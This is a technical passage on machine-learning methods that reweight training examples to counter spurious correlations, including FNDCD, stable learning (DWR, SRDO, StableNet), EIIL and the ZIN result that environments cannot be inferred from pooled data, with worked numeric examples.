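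The revision also reverses the main causal arrow. It argues that facts in the world determine whether a story is true, and that its truth influences how people react to it. The label therefore affects both the causal and the biased subgraph, while the environment affects only the biased one. Because the label and the environment jointly produce the biased subgraph, its relation to the label can vary between events. The revised causal graph can therefore account for the shift that the method is meant to correct, which FNDCD's graph cannot.

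The scores are only partly convincing as a guide to what is causal. In the paper's main example, a fake post compares COVID-19 with seasonal flu. An advertisement for masks gets a low node score of 0.154, and a comment about South Korea's testing and mortality rate gets 0.393. But a suggestion to introduce travel health cards, which has no obvious bearing on whether the post is true, gets 0.514.

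### How down-weighting reinforces the grass rule

With a prior of 0.9, GraphDE's rule gradually took the weight off the exceptions among the cow and camel photographs. FNDCD's lower priors make this happen faster. Photographs have no record of spread, so $R=1$. Take the Twitter prior of 0.7 and a classifier that goes by the background, giving probability 0.95 to the label the background suggests. The odds for a typical photograph are

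$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times 2\times 0.95=4.43$$

and its weight is 0.82. For an exception, such as a cow on sand, the odds are 0.23 and the weight is 0.19. If the classifier still uses only the background, retraining it on the weighted photographs adjusts its probabilities to the new proportions, and the next weights are more extreme.

| | Unweighted | First weights | After one refit | After two refits |
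|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a typical photograph | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Weight of an exception | 1 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Exceptions' share of total weight | 5% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

In the weighted data, the probability of a cow given grass rises from 0.95 to 0.988 and then to 0.997. Inverse probability weighting would lower it to 0.5, the value after an intervention on the background. FNDCD's rule makes the data less like the result of that intervention and gradually removes the overlap needed to estimate a causal effect.

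The result depends on the prior. Let $s$ be the share of examples that break the spurious rule. If a classifier that uses only the background is fully refitted in every round, the exceptions' share of the weight settles at

$$s^*=\max\left(0,\ s-\frac{(1-2s)(1-\alpha)}{2\alpha}\right)$$

With $\alpha=0.7$, the exceptions disappear if they make up 15% or less of the data, half the share the prior assigns to the biased component. With $\alpha=0.6$, the threshold is 20%. If 25% of the photographs broke the rule, their share would settle at about 14% under the Twitter prior.

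A classifier that uses the animal's shape fits all the photographs equally well. If it gives each correct label a probability of 0.99, every weight is 0.82, which only rescales the loss. In this example, the weighting either strengthens the grass rule or does nothing. A real network may learn some of the animal's shape before the exceptions lose their influence, so it may not rely on grass as much as the table suggests, but the weights still push it toward the grass rule.

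### When few samples are biased

The same rule can be right for other data. Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 posts, readers' replies dispute all the fake posts and none of the true ones. The other 100 posts concern one election, and annotators marked them all as fake, but replies dispute only 50 of them. The rule "disputed means fake" fits 950 posts and fails on the 50 undisputed election posts.

A classifier that follows this rule with probability 0.95 produces the weights in the table. The 50 misfits drop from 5% of the total weight to 1.2%, then to 0.3%. This time the change is useful, because at full weight they would teach the classifier that posts about this election are fake, which would not help it with the next news event.

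The calculation is the same in both cases because the weight depends only on how well the classifier fits an example. Most of the election data follows the stable rule, so the examples the classifier fits poorly are contamination, whereas most of the photographs follow the spurious rule, so the poorly fitted examples are the ones that show the rule is unreliable. FNDCD assumes that the majority follows the stable rule, and its objective does not test this assumption.

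The weight measures how well a post's label fits the general rule, regardless of where the label came from. Even in the election example, it does not identify the posts whose labels followed from the event. Annotators labelled all 100 posts in the same way, but the 50 with disputing replies agree with the general rule and keep a weight of 0.82.

FNDCD also needs the biased samples to remain hard to fit. The classifier takes the text as input, so it can learn to recognize the election and predict "fake" for all 100 posts, which would bring their weights back up to about 0.82. Gong and colleagues cite work on political news in which mentions of the White House were spuriously correlated with a story being true. They expect biased samples to fit badly, but they also warn that training on these samples embeds spurious correlations in the model, and once the model has learned such a correlation,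 the samples fit well. Down-weighting can slow that learning if it starts early enough, but it can't detect a correlation that the classifier already uses.

The inferred weights offer little evidence about which situation the news data are in. Most of them lie near the prior. Gong and colleagues propose to treat the posts with weights far from it as environment-biased, and they describe these posts as either difficult to classify or difficult to predict in their spread. They do not check whether the posts come from particular events or share some cue that fails elsewhere. (Read literally, their criterion would also include weights far above the prior, which belong to the posts that the model fits best.)

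### How the spread of a post changes its weight

Unlike photographs, posts also have an edge term, $R$, that can overturn these results. For an exception to get the same weight as a typical example, its $R$ must be 19 times as large, to make up for a label probability of 0.05 instead of 0.95. The average post in the Twitter training set has a graph of 52 nodes and therefore 51 edges, and FNDCD adds 51 randomly drawn pairs. Over these 102 pairs, an advantage of only about 3% on each multiplies to a factor of 19.

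Posts with an unusual combination of topic and label could therefore keep their weight if their spread is easy to predict. If it is hard to predict, they lose even more weight, and so do typical posts with an unusual pattern of replies. This favours stable features only if a predictable spread is a sign of them, and the failure analysis in the 2026 CSDA paper suggests that it often isn't. Models trained on deep, narrow reply trees (about four levels deep and nine posts wide) did badly on the shallow, wide trees (about two levels, with 19 posts per level) that are common for COVID-19 misinformation. A pattern of spread can be easy to predict in the training data because it is typical of the training topics.

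It is unclear how much the edge term matters in FNDCD as implemented. If the edge model gave the true state of each of the 102 pairs a probability of 0.55, $R$ would be about 17,000, and the weight would be almost exactly 1 regardless of the label. At 0.45, it would be almost 0. A plain product over pairs should thus push most weights to one of the two extremes, but the published weights cluster around the prior. The program may average over the pairs instead of multiplying, or the penalty for departing from the prior may hold the weights back. (The paper prints this penalty with a minus sign, which in a loss to be minimized would reward departures. It is probably a misprint.)

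When $R$ is close to 1, the weight depends mostly on the label. Under a prior of 0.7, even a perfectly fitted label can then raise the weight only to 0.82, which would explain the clustering. Most posts would then have nearly equal weights, and any effect of the weighting would come from the few that the model fitted badly.

### Whether hard examples should count for more or less

The conflict between FNDCD and the first CSDA is an instance of a more general one. *CMW-Net* (2022) describes two opposite approaches to weighting examples by their loss. Methods for imbalanced classes give more weight to examples with a higher loss, because these are more likely to belong to the rare class, whereas methods for wrong labels give more weight to examples with a lower loss, because these are more likely to be labelled correctly. Choosing between them is difficult when a dataset has both problems or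 when the user doesn't know which it has.

For spurious features, it also matters what the model that measures the loss has learned.

| Most badly fitted examples are | The model relies on | Effect of raising their weight | Effect of lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled exceptions, such as cows on sand | The spurious feature | Weakens the spurious rule | Strengthens the spurious rule |
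| Posts labelled according to one event | The stable feature | Teaches the model about the event | Protects the stable rule |
| Wrong labels | Either feature | Magnifies the mistakes | Reduces their influence |
| Correct but difficult, such as badly written digits | The stable feature | More practice on difficult cases | Lower accuracy on such cases |

A deliberately biased reference classifier makes the first row more likely. If the reference is known to rely on the background, the examples it gets wrong are mostly exceptions or mislabeled, and raising their weight is reasonable as long as wrong labels are rare. Lowering the weight of badly fitted examples would instead require a reference known to rely on the stable feature. FNDCD has no separate reference. It measures misfit with the classifier it is training, which may not rely on stable features.

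Real datasets can belong to several rows at once. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* notes that even the Waterbirds benchmark contains mislabelled pictures. If the model fits a mislabelled landbird and a real waterbird on land equally badly, a weighting function that only rises or only falls with the loss gives both the same weight.

*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018) presents a method that keeps any example that helps reduce the loss on a separate validation set, whatever the example's class or training loss. It therefore does not require choosing in advance which kind of example to favor. One test involved distinguishing handwritten fours from nines, with 5,000 training images. Even with 200 nines for each image of a four, the error rate rose by only about 2%, while the usual remedies for class imbalance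 did far worse.

This makes the weights depend on the validation set. If 95% of its photographs followed the grass rule, a training example that reinforced the rule would reduce the validation loss and keep its weight. A balanced set would give more weight to photographs of cows on sand and less to mislabelled camels, but someone would have to assemble it. For fake news, labelled posts about the next event do not exist yet. The closest substitute is to hold out whole past events from training, which requires a record of which event each post is about.

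## Sample weights that make features independent

All the weights so far depend on an example's label, either directly or through a model's success in predicting it. Stable learning, a family of methods developed largely at Tsinghua University, mostly computes weights from the inputs alone, without scoring any example as biased. It looks for weights that make the input features statistically independent, so that a model can no longer use one feature as a stand-in for another.

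The cow and camel photographs can be described by two features, the animal's shape and the ground. Weighting each photograph by $p(\text{shape})\,p(\text{ground})/p(\text{shape},\text{ground})$ makes these features independent. The weight is 0.53 for typical photographs and 10 for exceptions, the same 19 to 1 ratio as in inverse probability weighting. The two methods treat wrong labels differently. In the earlier example with 20 mislabelled camels, inverse probability weighting gives each mislabelled camel about ten times the weight of a correctly labelled camel on sand. Independence weighting gives them the same weight, because a camel's shape on sand is a common combination whatever the label. The weights also don't depend on how hard a model finds an example. The method requires shape and ground to be available as separate features.

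### Stable and unstable variables

Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, divide the features into stable variables $S$ and unstable variables $V$. In every environment, the outcome $Y$ satisfies

$$E[Y\mid S=s,V=v]=f(s)$$

with the same function $f$. Once $S$ is known, $V$ adds nothing to the expected outcome. The two may still be correlated, and that correlation may change between environments. The analyst has data from one environment and does not know which features are stable, so the basic methods treat all features alike.

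If $V$ adds no predictive information, using $V$ does not improve the predictions of a model that can represent $f$, given enough data. The problem arises when the model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent $f$.

### How an omitted curve gives weight to an irrelevant variable

Suppose a town's electricity use depends only on temperature, coded as −1 for cold, 0 for mild and 1 for hot days. The data cover 1,000 days and record whether the weather service issued a warning each day. Warnings have no effect on electricity use, but in this town they usually come on cold or hot days.

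| | Cold | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Days with a warning | 225 | 50 | 225 |
| Days without a warning | 25 | 450 | 25 |

The true relation is $Y=S+2S^2$. An analyst who leaves out the square and fits a straight line to temperature and warnings gets

$$\hat y=0.2+S+1.6\,V$$

where $V$ is 1 on days with a warning and 0 otherwise. The warning has a large coefficient because it partly replaces the missing term $g(S)=2S^2$. Temperature and warnings are uncorrelated here, so the size of the leak is simply

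$$\beta_V=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(V,g(S))}{\operatorname{Var}(V)}=\frac{0.4}{0.25}=1.6$$

The independence weights are 0.56 for each of the 900 days that follow the usual pattern and 5 for each of the 100 that do not. In the weighted data, half of the days in each temperature group (cold, mild and hot) have a warning, so the covariance in the formula is zero and the regression becomes $\hat y=1+S$. The next table gives the mean squared errors, including those for a town where warnings usually come on mild days.

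| Regression | Training data | Warnings unrelated to temperature | Pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, no weights | 0.36 | 1.64 | 2.92 |
| Straight line, independence weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With the square, no weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights stop the model from using the warnings to compensate for the missing square, but they do not correct the model, which is now wrong by one unit every day. This makes it perform worse on data like the training data. A model that includes the square needs no weights. In *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, Yu, Cui and colleagues (2022) therefore build misspecification into their simulated data, because without it ordinary regression would find the stable variables by itself.

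### Finding the weights

Kuang and colleagues' method, Decorrelated Weighting Regression (DWR), removes linear correlations. In its simplest form, it chooses weights that minimize

$$\sum_{i\neq j}\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,X_j;w)^2$$

where the covariance is that of features $i$ and $j$ in the weighted data. The full method learns the regression at the same time and limits how uneven the weights may be.

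DWR would not help with the electricity data. Warnings are equally common on cold and hot days, so their correlation with temperature is already zero. Equal weights therefore minimize the objective, and the leak remains. Kuang and colleagues suggest adding higher powers of the features where needed, and here adding the square of the temperature would be enough.

In their simulations, the outcome was a linear function of five stable variables plus the product of three of them, which the regression omitted. Biased sampling made one of five unstable variables correlate with the outcome. With 2,000 samples, DWR reduced the total error in the unstable variables' coefficients from 0.332 to 0.077. The average prediction error across test environments fell only from 0.514 to 0.473, but its standard deviation fell from 0.090 to 0.012. As in the electricity example, DWR did worse than ordinary regression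 when the correlation in the test data was similar to the one in training.

Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, also remove nonlinear dependence. Their method, SRDO, makes a second dataset by drawing each feature separately at random from its own column, which breaks every link between features. A classifier then learns to distinguish the original rows from the shuffled ones, and its odds give the weights:

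$$w(x)\propto\frac{P(\text{shuffled}\mid x)}{P(\text{original}\mid x)}\propto\frac{p(x_1)\,p(x_2)\cdots p(x_p)}{p(x_1,\dots,x_p)}$$

A mild day with a warning is more common in the shuffled data than in the original, so it gets a high weight. With a perfect classifier, SRDO would recover the weights 0.56 and 5.

### What the theory guarantees

In *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) treat these methods as feature selection. They define the minimal stable variable set as the smallest set $S$ for which $E[Y\mid S]=E[Y\mid X]$, where $X$ is the full set of features. If the weights make all features independent, a weighted linear regression gives every variable outside this set a coefficient of zero, even when the true relation is nonlinear.

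The guarantee is weaker for variables inside the set. For each variable, some independence weights give a nonzero coefficient, but others may give zero. If cold days used as much electricity as hot ones, the weights 0.56 and 5 would give temperature a coefficient of zero too, even though it is the only variable that matters for the outcome. Xu and colleagues consider such cases very rare.

The result assumes infinite data, perfect weights, and joint overlap, meaning that every combination of feature values can occur. The test data may differ from the training data only by covariate shift, a change in how often different inputs occur while the outcome's distribution for a given input stays the same. Test inputs must also stay within the range seen in training. The theory covers regression with squared loss and binary classification, and may not extend to more classes. With finite data, Xu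 and colleagues' bound on the coefficient error has one part that shrinks as the sample grows and another that remains until the weights become accurate.

### StableNet: weights for learned features

An image doesn't come with separate variables for shape and ground, so *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) applies sample weighting to the features that a network learns. Its method, StableNet, tries to make all of these features independent, because nothing indicates which ones describe the object and which describe the background.

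To detect nonlinear dependence, StableNet passes each feature $z$ through several random waves, called random Fourier features:

$$h(z)=\sqrt2\cos(\omega z+\phi),\qquad \omega\sim N(0,1),\quad \phi\sim\text{Uniform}(0,2\pi)$$

It then measures the covariances between the waves of one feature and those of another. In the electricity data, a wave with $\phi=0$ has one value on cold and hot days and another on mild ones, so it is correlated with the warnings even though the temperature is not. Zhang and colleagues find five waves per feature sufficient in practice. With $\hat\Sigma_{ij}(w)$ as the matrix of weighted covariances for features $i$ and $j$, the weights minimize

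$$\sum_{i<j}\big\|\hat\Sigma_{ij}(w)\big\|_F^2$$

which is the sum of all the squared covariances. (The printed formula multiplies both features by the weight, so the weight enters squared. Weights that make the features independent therefore do not generally bring it to zero.)

Training alternates between updating the network to minimize the weighted classification loss and adjusting the sample weights to the network's new features. Because each step uses only a small batch of images, StableNet keeps running averages of features and weights from earlier batches. It uses these averages when learning the current batch's weights, which makes the results less variable. The trained network classifies new images without sample weights.

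Zhang and colleagues trained models on pictures from several sources and tested them on pictures from another. In some tests, one training source had five times as many pictures as each of the others. NICO contains photographs of objects in varied contexts, and in the test that used it, the dominant context differed by class.

| Dataset and training sources | Ordinary network | Best competitor | StableNet |
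|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, similar sizes | 79.9% | 85.2% | 84.7% |
| PACS, one dominant | 72.9% | 76.1% | 79.7% |
| VLCS, similar sizes | 72.5% | 76.2% | 77.7% |
| VLCS, one dominant | 61.5% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| NICO, one dominant | 51.7% | 57.6% | 59.8% |

StableNet's lead over the best competitor was larger when one source domain dominated the training data. On NICO, a version that removed only linear correlations performed worse than the full method, so the random Fourier features contributed to the gain.

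Xu and colleagues' theorem does not explain these results because it concerns a linear regression on fixed features, whereas StableNet's features change as the weights change. The weights can weaken the dependence between features but generally cannot remove it. Making $p$ features uncorrelated, with weighted means of zero and a fixed total weight, imposes $p(p+1)/2+1$ equations on the weights. ResNet-18, the network in these tests, has 512 features in its last layer, which gives 131,329 equations, but PACS has only about 10,000 images.

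### The cost in variance

Shen and colleagues show what the weights gain and lose in a linear regression. Let $\delta$ bound the size of the omitted term, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let $\gamma^2$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the features' weighted covariance matrix, which is near zero when some features nearly duplicate others. For weights that average 1, the error in the coefficients is of the order

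$$\frac{\delta}{\gamma}+\frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{E[w^2]}{n}}$$

Decorrelation raises $\gamma$, which reduces the first term, the bias. But uneven weights raise $E[w^2]$, which lowers the effective sample size, $n/E[w^2]$. In the electricity example, it is 360 of the 1,000 days. In Shen and colleagues' simulations with strongly correlated features, SRDO's coefficient error with 500 samples was 3.42, slightly worse than ordinary regression's 3.24. With 10,000 samples, SRDO's error was 2.76, compared with 3.17 for ordinary regression.

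The cost rises steeply with the correlation. Take two normally distributed features with correlation $\rho$, and weights that make them independent without changing the distribution of either. The effective share of a large sample is then

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}=\frac{\sqrt{1-4\rho^2}}{1-\rho^2}$$

The effective share is 88% for a correlation of 0.3 and 71% for 0.4. At 0.5 and above, $E[w^2]$ is infinite and the effective share tends to zero, because a few extreme examples receive most of the weight.

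Yu and colleagues tested DWR and SRDO on stable variables that had a correlation of 0.9 with one another. DWR's effective sample size fell to as little as a tenth of the actual sample size. With 1,000 samples, the average prediction error was 0.586 for DWR and 0.601 for SRDO, compared with 0.435 for ordinary regression.

Removing every correlation is unnecessary, since only those between stable and unstable variables do harm. Yu and colleagues' own method, SVI, uses a sparse regression to estimate the probability $\mu_i$ that each feature is stable. It then multiplies the covariance of features $i$ and $j$ in the objective by $1-\mu_i\mu_j$, so two features that both appear stable may stay correlated. This reduced the error to 0.356, but the weights now depend on the outcome, and an early mistake about which features are stable could cause errors in later rounds. *Stable Learning via Differentiated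 Variable Decorrelation* (2020) instead removes correlations between groups of features, but forming the groups requires environment labels.

### Averaging several sets of weights

When there are more examples than equations, many sets of weights remove the correlations equally well, so the result depends on where the optimization starts. Ten features give only 56 equations, for instance, while a dataset may have 1,000 examples. In *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) run the same method from ten random starting points and average each example's ten weights.

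They prove that for a strict version of DWR, and for SRDO with a suitable class of weighting functions, the solutions form a convex set, so an average of solutions is also a solution. Averaging makes the weights more even because high weights in one run partly cancel low ones in another. If the runs have variance $v$ and correlation $c$, the variance of the average of $K$ runs is

$$v\left(\frac1K+\frac{K-1}{K}\,c\right)$$

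With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, this is 55% of the original variance. The bias stays the same, and runs that all give the same weights gain nothing. Yu and colleagues found little further improvement beyond ten runs. (Kuang and colleagues' original penalty on squared weights also favours the more even solutions, and the 2025 paper states DWR's objective without it.)

The next table shows average prediction errors for stable variables with a correlation of 0.9.

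| Samples | Ordinary regression | DWR | DWR, averaged | SRDO | SRDO, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.393 | 0.600 | 0.507 | 0.405 | 0.392 |
| 2,000 | 0.388 | 0.464 | 0.407 | 0.410 | 0.407 |
| 15,000 | 0.382 | 0.391 | 0.375 | 0.428 | 0.418 |

Averaging helped both methods at every sample size, but in most cases they still did worse than ordinary regression. DWR needed 15,000 samples to do better. With 1,000 samples, the averaged SRDO weights lowered the error in the worst test environment from 0.502 to 0.475. SVI was already better than ordinary regression at this size, and averaging lowered its error from 0.376 to 0.359.

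The weights were more useful when the unstable variables were also correlated with each other. With a correlation of 0.7 within each group and 1,000 samples, ordinary regression had an error of 0.532, SRDO 0.460 and averaged SRDO 0.455. The largest gains came with small neural networks fitted to nonlinear data. With 15,000 samples, the error was 0.221 without weights, 0.244 with SRDO and 0.163 with averaged SRDO.

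### Random weights as simulated environments

In *Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting*, He, Shen and colleagues (2023) draw many random weightings instead of looking for the right one, and treat each weighted dataset as a separate environment. The weights depend only on the inputs, so the relation between inputs and outcome is the same in every environment, while the correlations among inputs vary.

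In the electricity data, suppose we weight the 100 unusual days by 3 in one simulated environment and by 0.5 in another. The coefficient of the warning is then 1.0 in the first and 1.79 in the second, while the coefficient of temperature is 1 in both. He and colleagues add a penalty on such instability, similar to the one in invariant risk minimization, so the model learns to rely on temperature. They draw new weightings at every training step because the warning could look stable by chance across a small set of them.

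A theorem states that the coefficients of stable variables vary less across weightings than those of unstable ones if two conditions hold. The weightings must leave the variances and correlations of the features unchanged, and the covariance between the omitted term and the stable variable must vary less than its covariance with the unstable one. In the paper's proof, which uses one standardized variable of each kind, the second condition is equivalent to the conclusion once the first holds. The theorem therefore describes when the method works but gives little reason to expect that real data meet the condition. Weightings that favoured hot days over cold ones would also change the temperature coefficient, because the slope of the curve differs between its two halves.

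In simulations with 1,000 training samples, a version of the method had an average squared error of 0.418, against 0.577 for ordinary training, 0.517 for DWR and 0.594 for SRDO. The best competitor, EIIL, which divides the data into inferred environments, had 0.476. But EIIL did equally well with 30 features, and using environments made by clustering the inputs did slightly better when the nonlinear term was strongest.

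### Changed relations and parts of one object

Stable learning cannot correct a change in the relation between the stable features and the label. If the town switches to electric heating and now uses 3 units on cold days, the weighted regression still predicts 0 for those days, because data from before the switch lack the necessary information however they are weighted. The same applies to the hospitals with different diagnostic criteria. Covariate shift excludes such changes by definition.

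Treating all features alike is also a problem within an object, because decorrelating every pair separates a cow's head from its body just as it separates the cow from the grass. Suppose a network has one feature for a cow-like head and another for a cow-like body, each present in half of the 1,000 photographs, and the two agree in 980 of them. Independence weights then give half of the total weight to the 20 photographs where they disagree, perhaps because the head is out of the frame. The effective sample size drops to 78, compared with 190 when removing the link between animal and ground. Parts of an object usually occur together more reliably than an object and its background, so they can dominate the weights even though their correlation is harmless. SVI was designed to avoid this for tabular data, but StableNet has no such protection.

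Decorrelation also assumes features that separate the object from the background. If the animal is coded as 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the ground as 1 for grass and −1 for sand, a network might learn the sum and difference of these numbers instead of the numbers themselves. In the cow and camel photographs, the sum and difference are already uncorrelated, so an objective like DWR's would leave every weight at 1 and the link between cows and grass intact. No weighting can make the sum and difference fully independent either, because exactly one of them is zero in every photograph and weights can't create the missing combinations.

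## Inferring environments from unlabelled mixtures, and why it can be impossible

Random weighting creates artificial environments from a single dataset. Invariant learning usually starts from real environments and keeps the features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. This requires knowing which environment each example came from, which several methods try to infer from pooled data.

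### What environment labels add

Let $\Phi(x)$ be a network's description of an input. The description is invariant if

$$E[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_1]=E[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_2]$$

for every value $h$ and every pair of environments. In the two-country version of the cow photographs, with $y=1$ for a cow, the background fails this test, because the two sides are 0.98 and 0.92 on grass, while shape passes.

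The invariant risk minimization (IRM) of Arjovsky and colleagues turns the test into a penalty. It multiplies the classifier's output scores by a number $w$, normally 1. If a small change in $w$ would lower the loss in one environment, the classifier is not the best one for that environment. Training therefore minimizes

$$\sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_w R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|_{w=1}\Big]$$

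If the figures for sand mirror those for grass, a classifier that gives probability 0.95 to the animal the background suggests has a slope of −0.09 in the first country, where it should be more confident, and +0.09 in the second, where it should be less confident. The two slopes cancel on the pooled photographs, so IRM cannot penalize the grass rule without the country labels.

Environment labels do not guarantee success. IRM's theory covers linear data with many environments, and on image benchmarks neither IRM nor related methods consistently beat ERM. *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) partly explains why. In its linear example, the label has noise variance $b$, and the spurious variable is the label plus noise of variance $c$. ERM gives the spurious variable a weight of about $b/(b+c)$, so it relies mostly on the cause when $c$ is much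 larger than $b$ in the training domains.

### EIIL: finding the split that breaks a classifier

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use the IRM penalty in reverse. Their method, EIIL, starts with a reference classifier $\tilde\Phi$, usually trained by ERM. It keeps this classifier fixed and looks for environments in which the classifier violates invariance as much as possible. Each example $i$ has a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, and the search maximizes

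$$\big\|\nabla_w\tilde R^e(w\cdot\tilde\Phi,q)\big\|_{w=1},\qquad \tilde R^e(\tilde\Phi,q)=\frac1N\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell\big(\tilde\Phi(x_i),y_i\big)$$

With two environments, this means one free number per example. EIIL then trains a new classifier from scratch with an invariant learning method, treating the inferred environments as real.

Proposition 1 of the paper covers the ideal case where the reference model relies only on a binary spurious feature $z$. A split that violates invariance as much as possible then puts all examples with $y=z$ in one environment and all examples with $y\neq z$ in the other. For the cow photographs, this separates the 950 typical pictures from the 50 exceptions. Grass always indicates a cow in one environment and never in the other, which is a much stronger contrast than 98% against 92%.

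Like Just Train Twice, EIIL thus uses the reference model's errors to identify exceptions, and gives them more weight. The IRM objective sums the average loss of each environment, so each of the 50 exceptions counts 19 times as much as a typical photograph, the same ratio as in inverse probability weighting. The penalty also discourages the classifier from using the background.

Creager and colleagues tested EIIL on a version of US census data in which race and sex predicted income in the training data, but the relation was reversed in the test data. Accuracy was 31.1% for ERM, 61.3% for a method that reweights examples adversarially, and 78.8% for EIIL. In a second test, on recognizing toxic online comments, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for a method that used group labels in training. All three methods in the comment test used worst-group validation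 accuracy for tuning, so they all needed some group labels.

### Colored MNIST and the choice of reference

The two-class version of Colored MNIST shows what EIIL depends on. Images are labelled by whether the digit is below 5, but a random 25% of the labels are wrong. Colour matches the resulting label for 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set. In the pooled training data, colour therefore matches the label for 85% of the images and shape for 75%, so ERM relies more on colour than on shape even with unlimited data.

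| | Environment labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 86.3% | 13.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| EIIL | No | 73.7% | 68.4% |

EIIL did at least as well as IRM without seeing the environment labels, though its lead of 2.9 points is about as large as the standard deviation of either result. Creager and colleagues attribute this performance to the stronger contrast between the environments EIIL infers, since colour agrees with the label for 80% of images in one original environment and 90% in the other. Shape remains stable under EIIL's split because colour depends on the digit only through the label, so shape predicts the label correctly for 75% of the images whether or not colour agrees with it.

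Now suppose that only 5% of the labels are wrong. Shape then predicts the label correctly for 95% of the images and colour for 85%, so ERM learns shape and misclassifies only the mislabelled images. EIIL puts the correctly labelled images in one environment and the mislabelled ones in the other. Shape is always right in the first and always wrong in the second, while colour is right for 85% of the images in both. The invariant learner therefore discards shape and keeps colour.

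Creager and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels. Above 20%, EIIL matched or beat IRM. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM, and below 10% it failed while ERM did well. EIIL did well at every noise level when the reference was a hand-coded colour classifier, so the failures came from the original reference. Creager and colleagues suggest choosing a reference whose accuracy drops sharply on validation data with the expected kind of shift, but this requires data from another environment.

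### Two worlds with the same training data

A better algorithm cannot remove this dependence on outside information. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with two possible worlds. In both, each example has a shape and a colour that are independent given the label. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label.

| | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| World A, environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
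| World A, environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| World B, environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| World B, environment 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Either world, pooled | 75% | 85% |

World A is Colored MNIST, where shape determines the label apart from random errors, and colour follows the label. In World B, colour determines the label and shape follows the label. If the environments are equally large, the pooled data have the same distribution in both worlds. Both features agree with the label in 63.75% of examples, only colour in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%.

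An algorithm that receives only the pooled examples must therefore treat both worlds alike. If it relies on colour, it fails in World A when the colours change, and if it relies on shape, it fails in World B when the shapes change. Environment labels make the choice easy, because only one feature has the same percentage in both environments.

The paper's Theorem 1 generalizes the example. For any pooled distribution in which the spurious features are related to the label, another process generates the same inputs and labels but has a different set of stable features, including at least one that was spurious before. "Stable" here means a direct cause of the label. The proof relies on the fact that a joint probability can be factored in any order:

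$$P(X_v,X_s,Y)=P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid X_s,Y)$$

Here $X_v$ is the stable feature and $X_s$ the spurious one. The right side can be read as a process that draws $X_s$ first, then the label from $X_s$, and $X_v$ last. This process reproduces the data with the roles of the two features exchanged. If the last step varies between environments around the same average, as shape does in World B, $X_v$ becomes unstable.

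The original cow photographs are partly exempt. Shape agrees with the label in every pooled picture, so it must agree in every picture from both countries, whichever photographs came from which. The theorem still allows that the background causes the label and shape follows from it, in which case shape might fail in some later environment, but knowledge of cows rules this out. The tie matters most when no feature predicts the label perfectly, which is usual in medicine and in fake news detection.

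To test the result, Lin and colleagues built MCOLOR, a second set of coloured digits that follows World B. In its test data, shape agrees with the label for only 10% of images.

| | Environment labels | Test accuracy, Colored MNIST | Test accuracy, MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the stable feature alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
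| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |

Only IRM, which had the environment labels, did well on both datasets. EIIL discarded colour on both, although colour is the stable feature in MCOLOR. ERM and Learning from Failure did badly on Colored MNIST. For each method without environment labels, training accuracy differed by at most 1.5 points between the two datasets, as expected if the training data were equivalent.

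### One set of weights for both worlds

The same argument applies to sample weights. If colour is the spurious feature, inverse probability weighting divides by 0.85 or 0.15, depending on whether colour agrees with the label. If shape is spurious, it divides by 0.75 or 0.25.

| Features that agree with the label | Share of examples | Correct weight in World A | Correct weight in World B |
|---|---|---|---|
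| Both | 63.75% | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Only shape | 11.25% | 6.67 | 1.33 |
| Only colour | 21.25% | 1.18 | 4 |
| Neither | 3.75% | 6.67 | 4 |

In World A, an example in which only shape agrees should count almost six times as much as one in which only colour agrees, but in World B it should count a third as much. Any rule that computes weights from inputs and labels alone gives the same weights in both worlds, so it must be wrong in at least one. This holds whether the rule raises or lowers the weight of hard examples, and whether it uses a biased reference classifier or a mixture model like FNDCD's. The record of how a post spread doesn't help, because it is part of the input.

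Such rules can still work in practice if their assumptions are correct. A method that treats the more easily learned feature as spurious will succeed wherever that feature is spurious, but this can't be checked from the training data alone. Tuning a method on a validation set that has group labels or comes from a different environment adds information from outside the training data, because results on that set show which feature fails.

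### Invariant subgraphs

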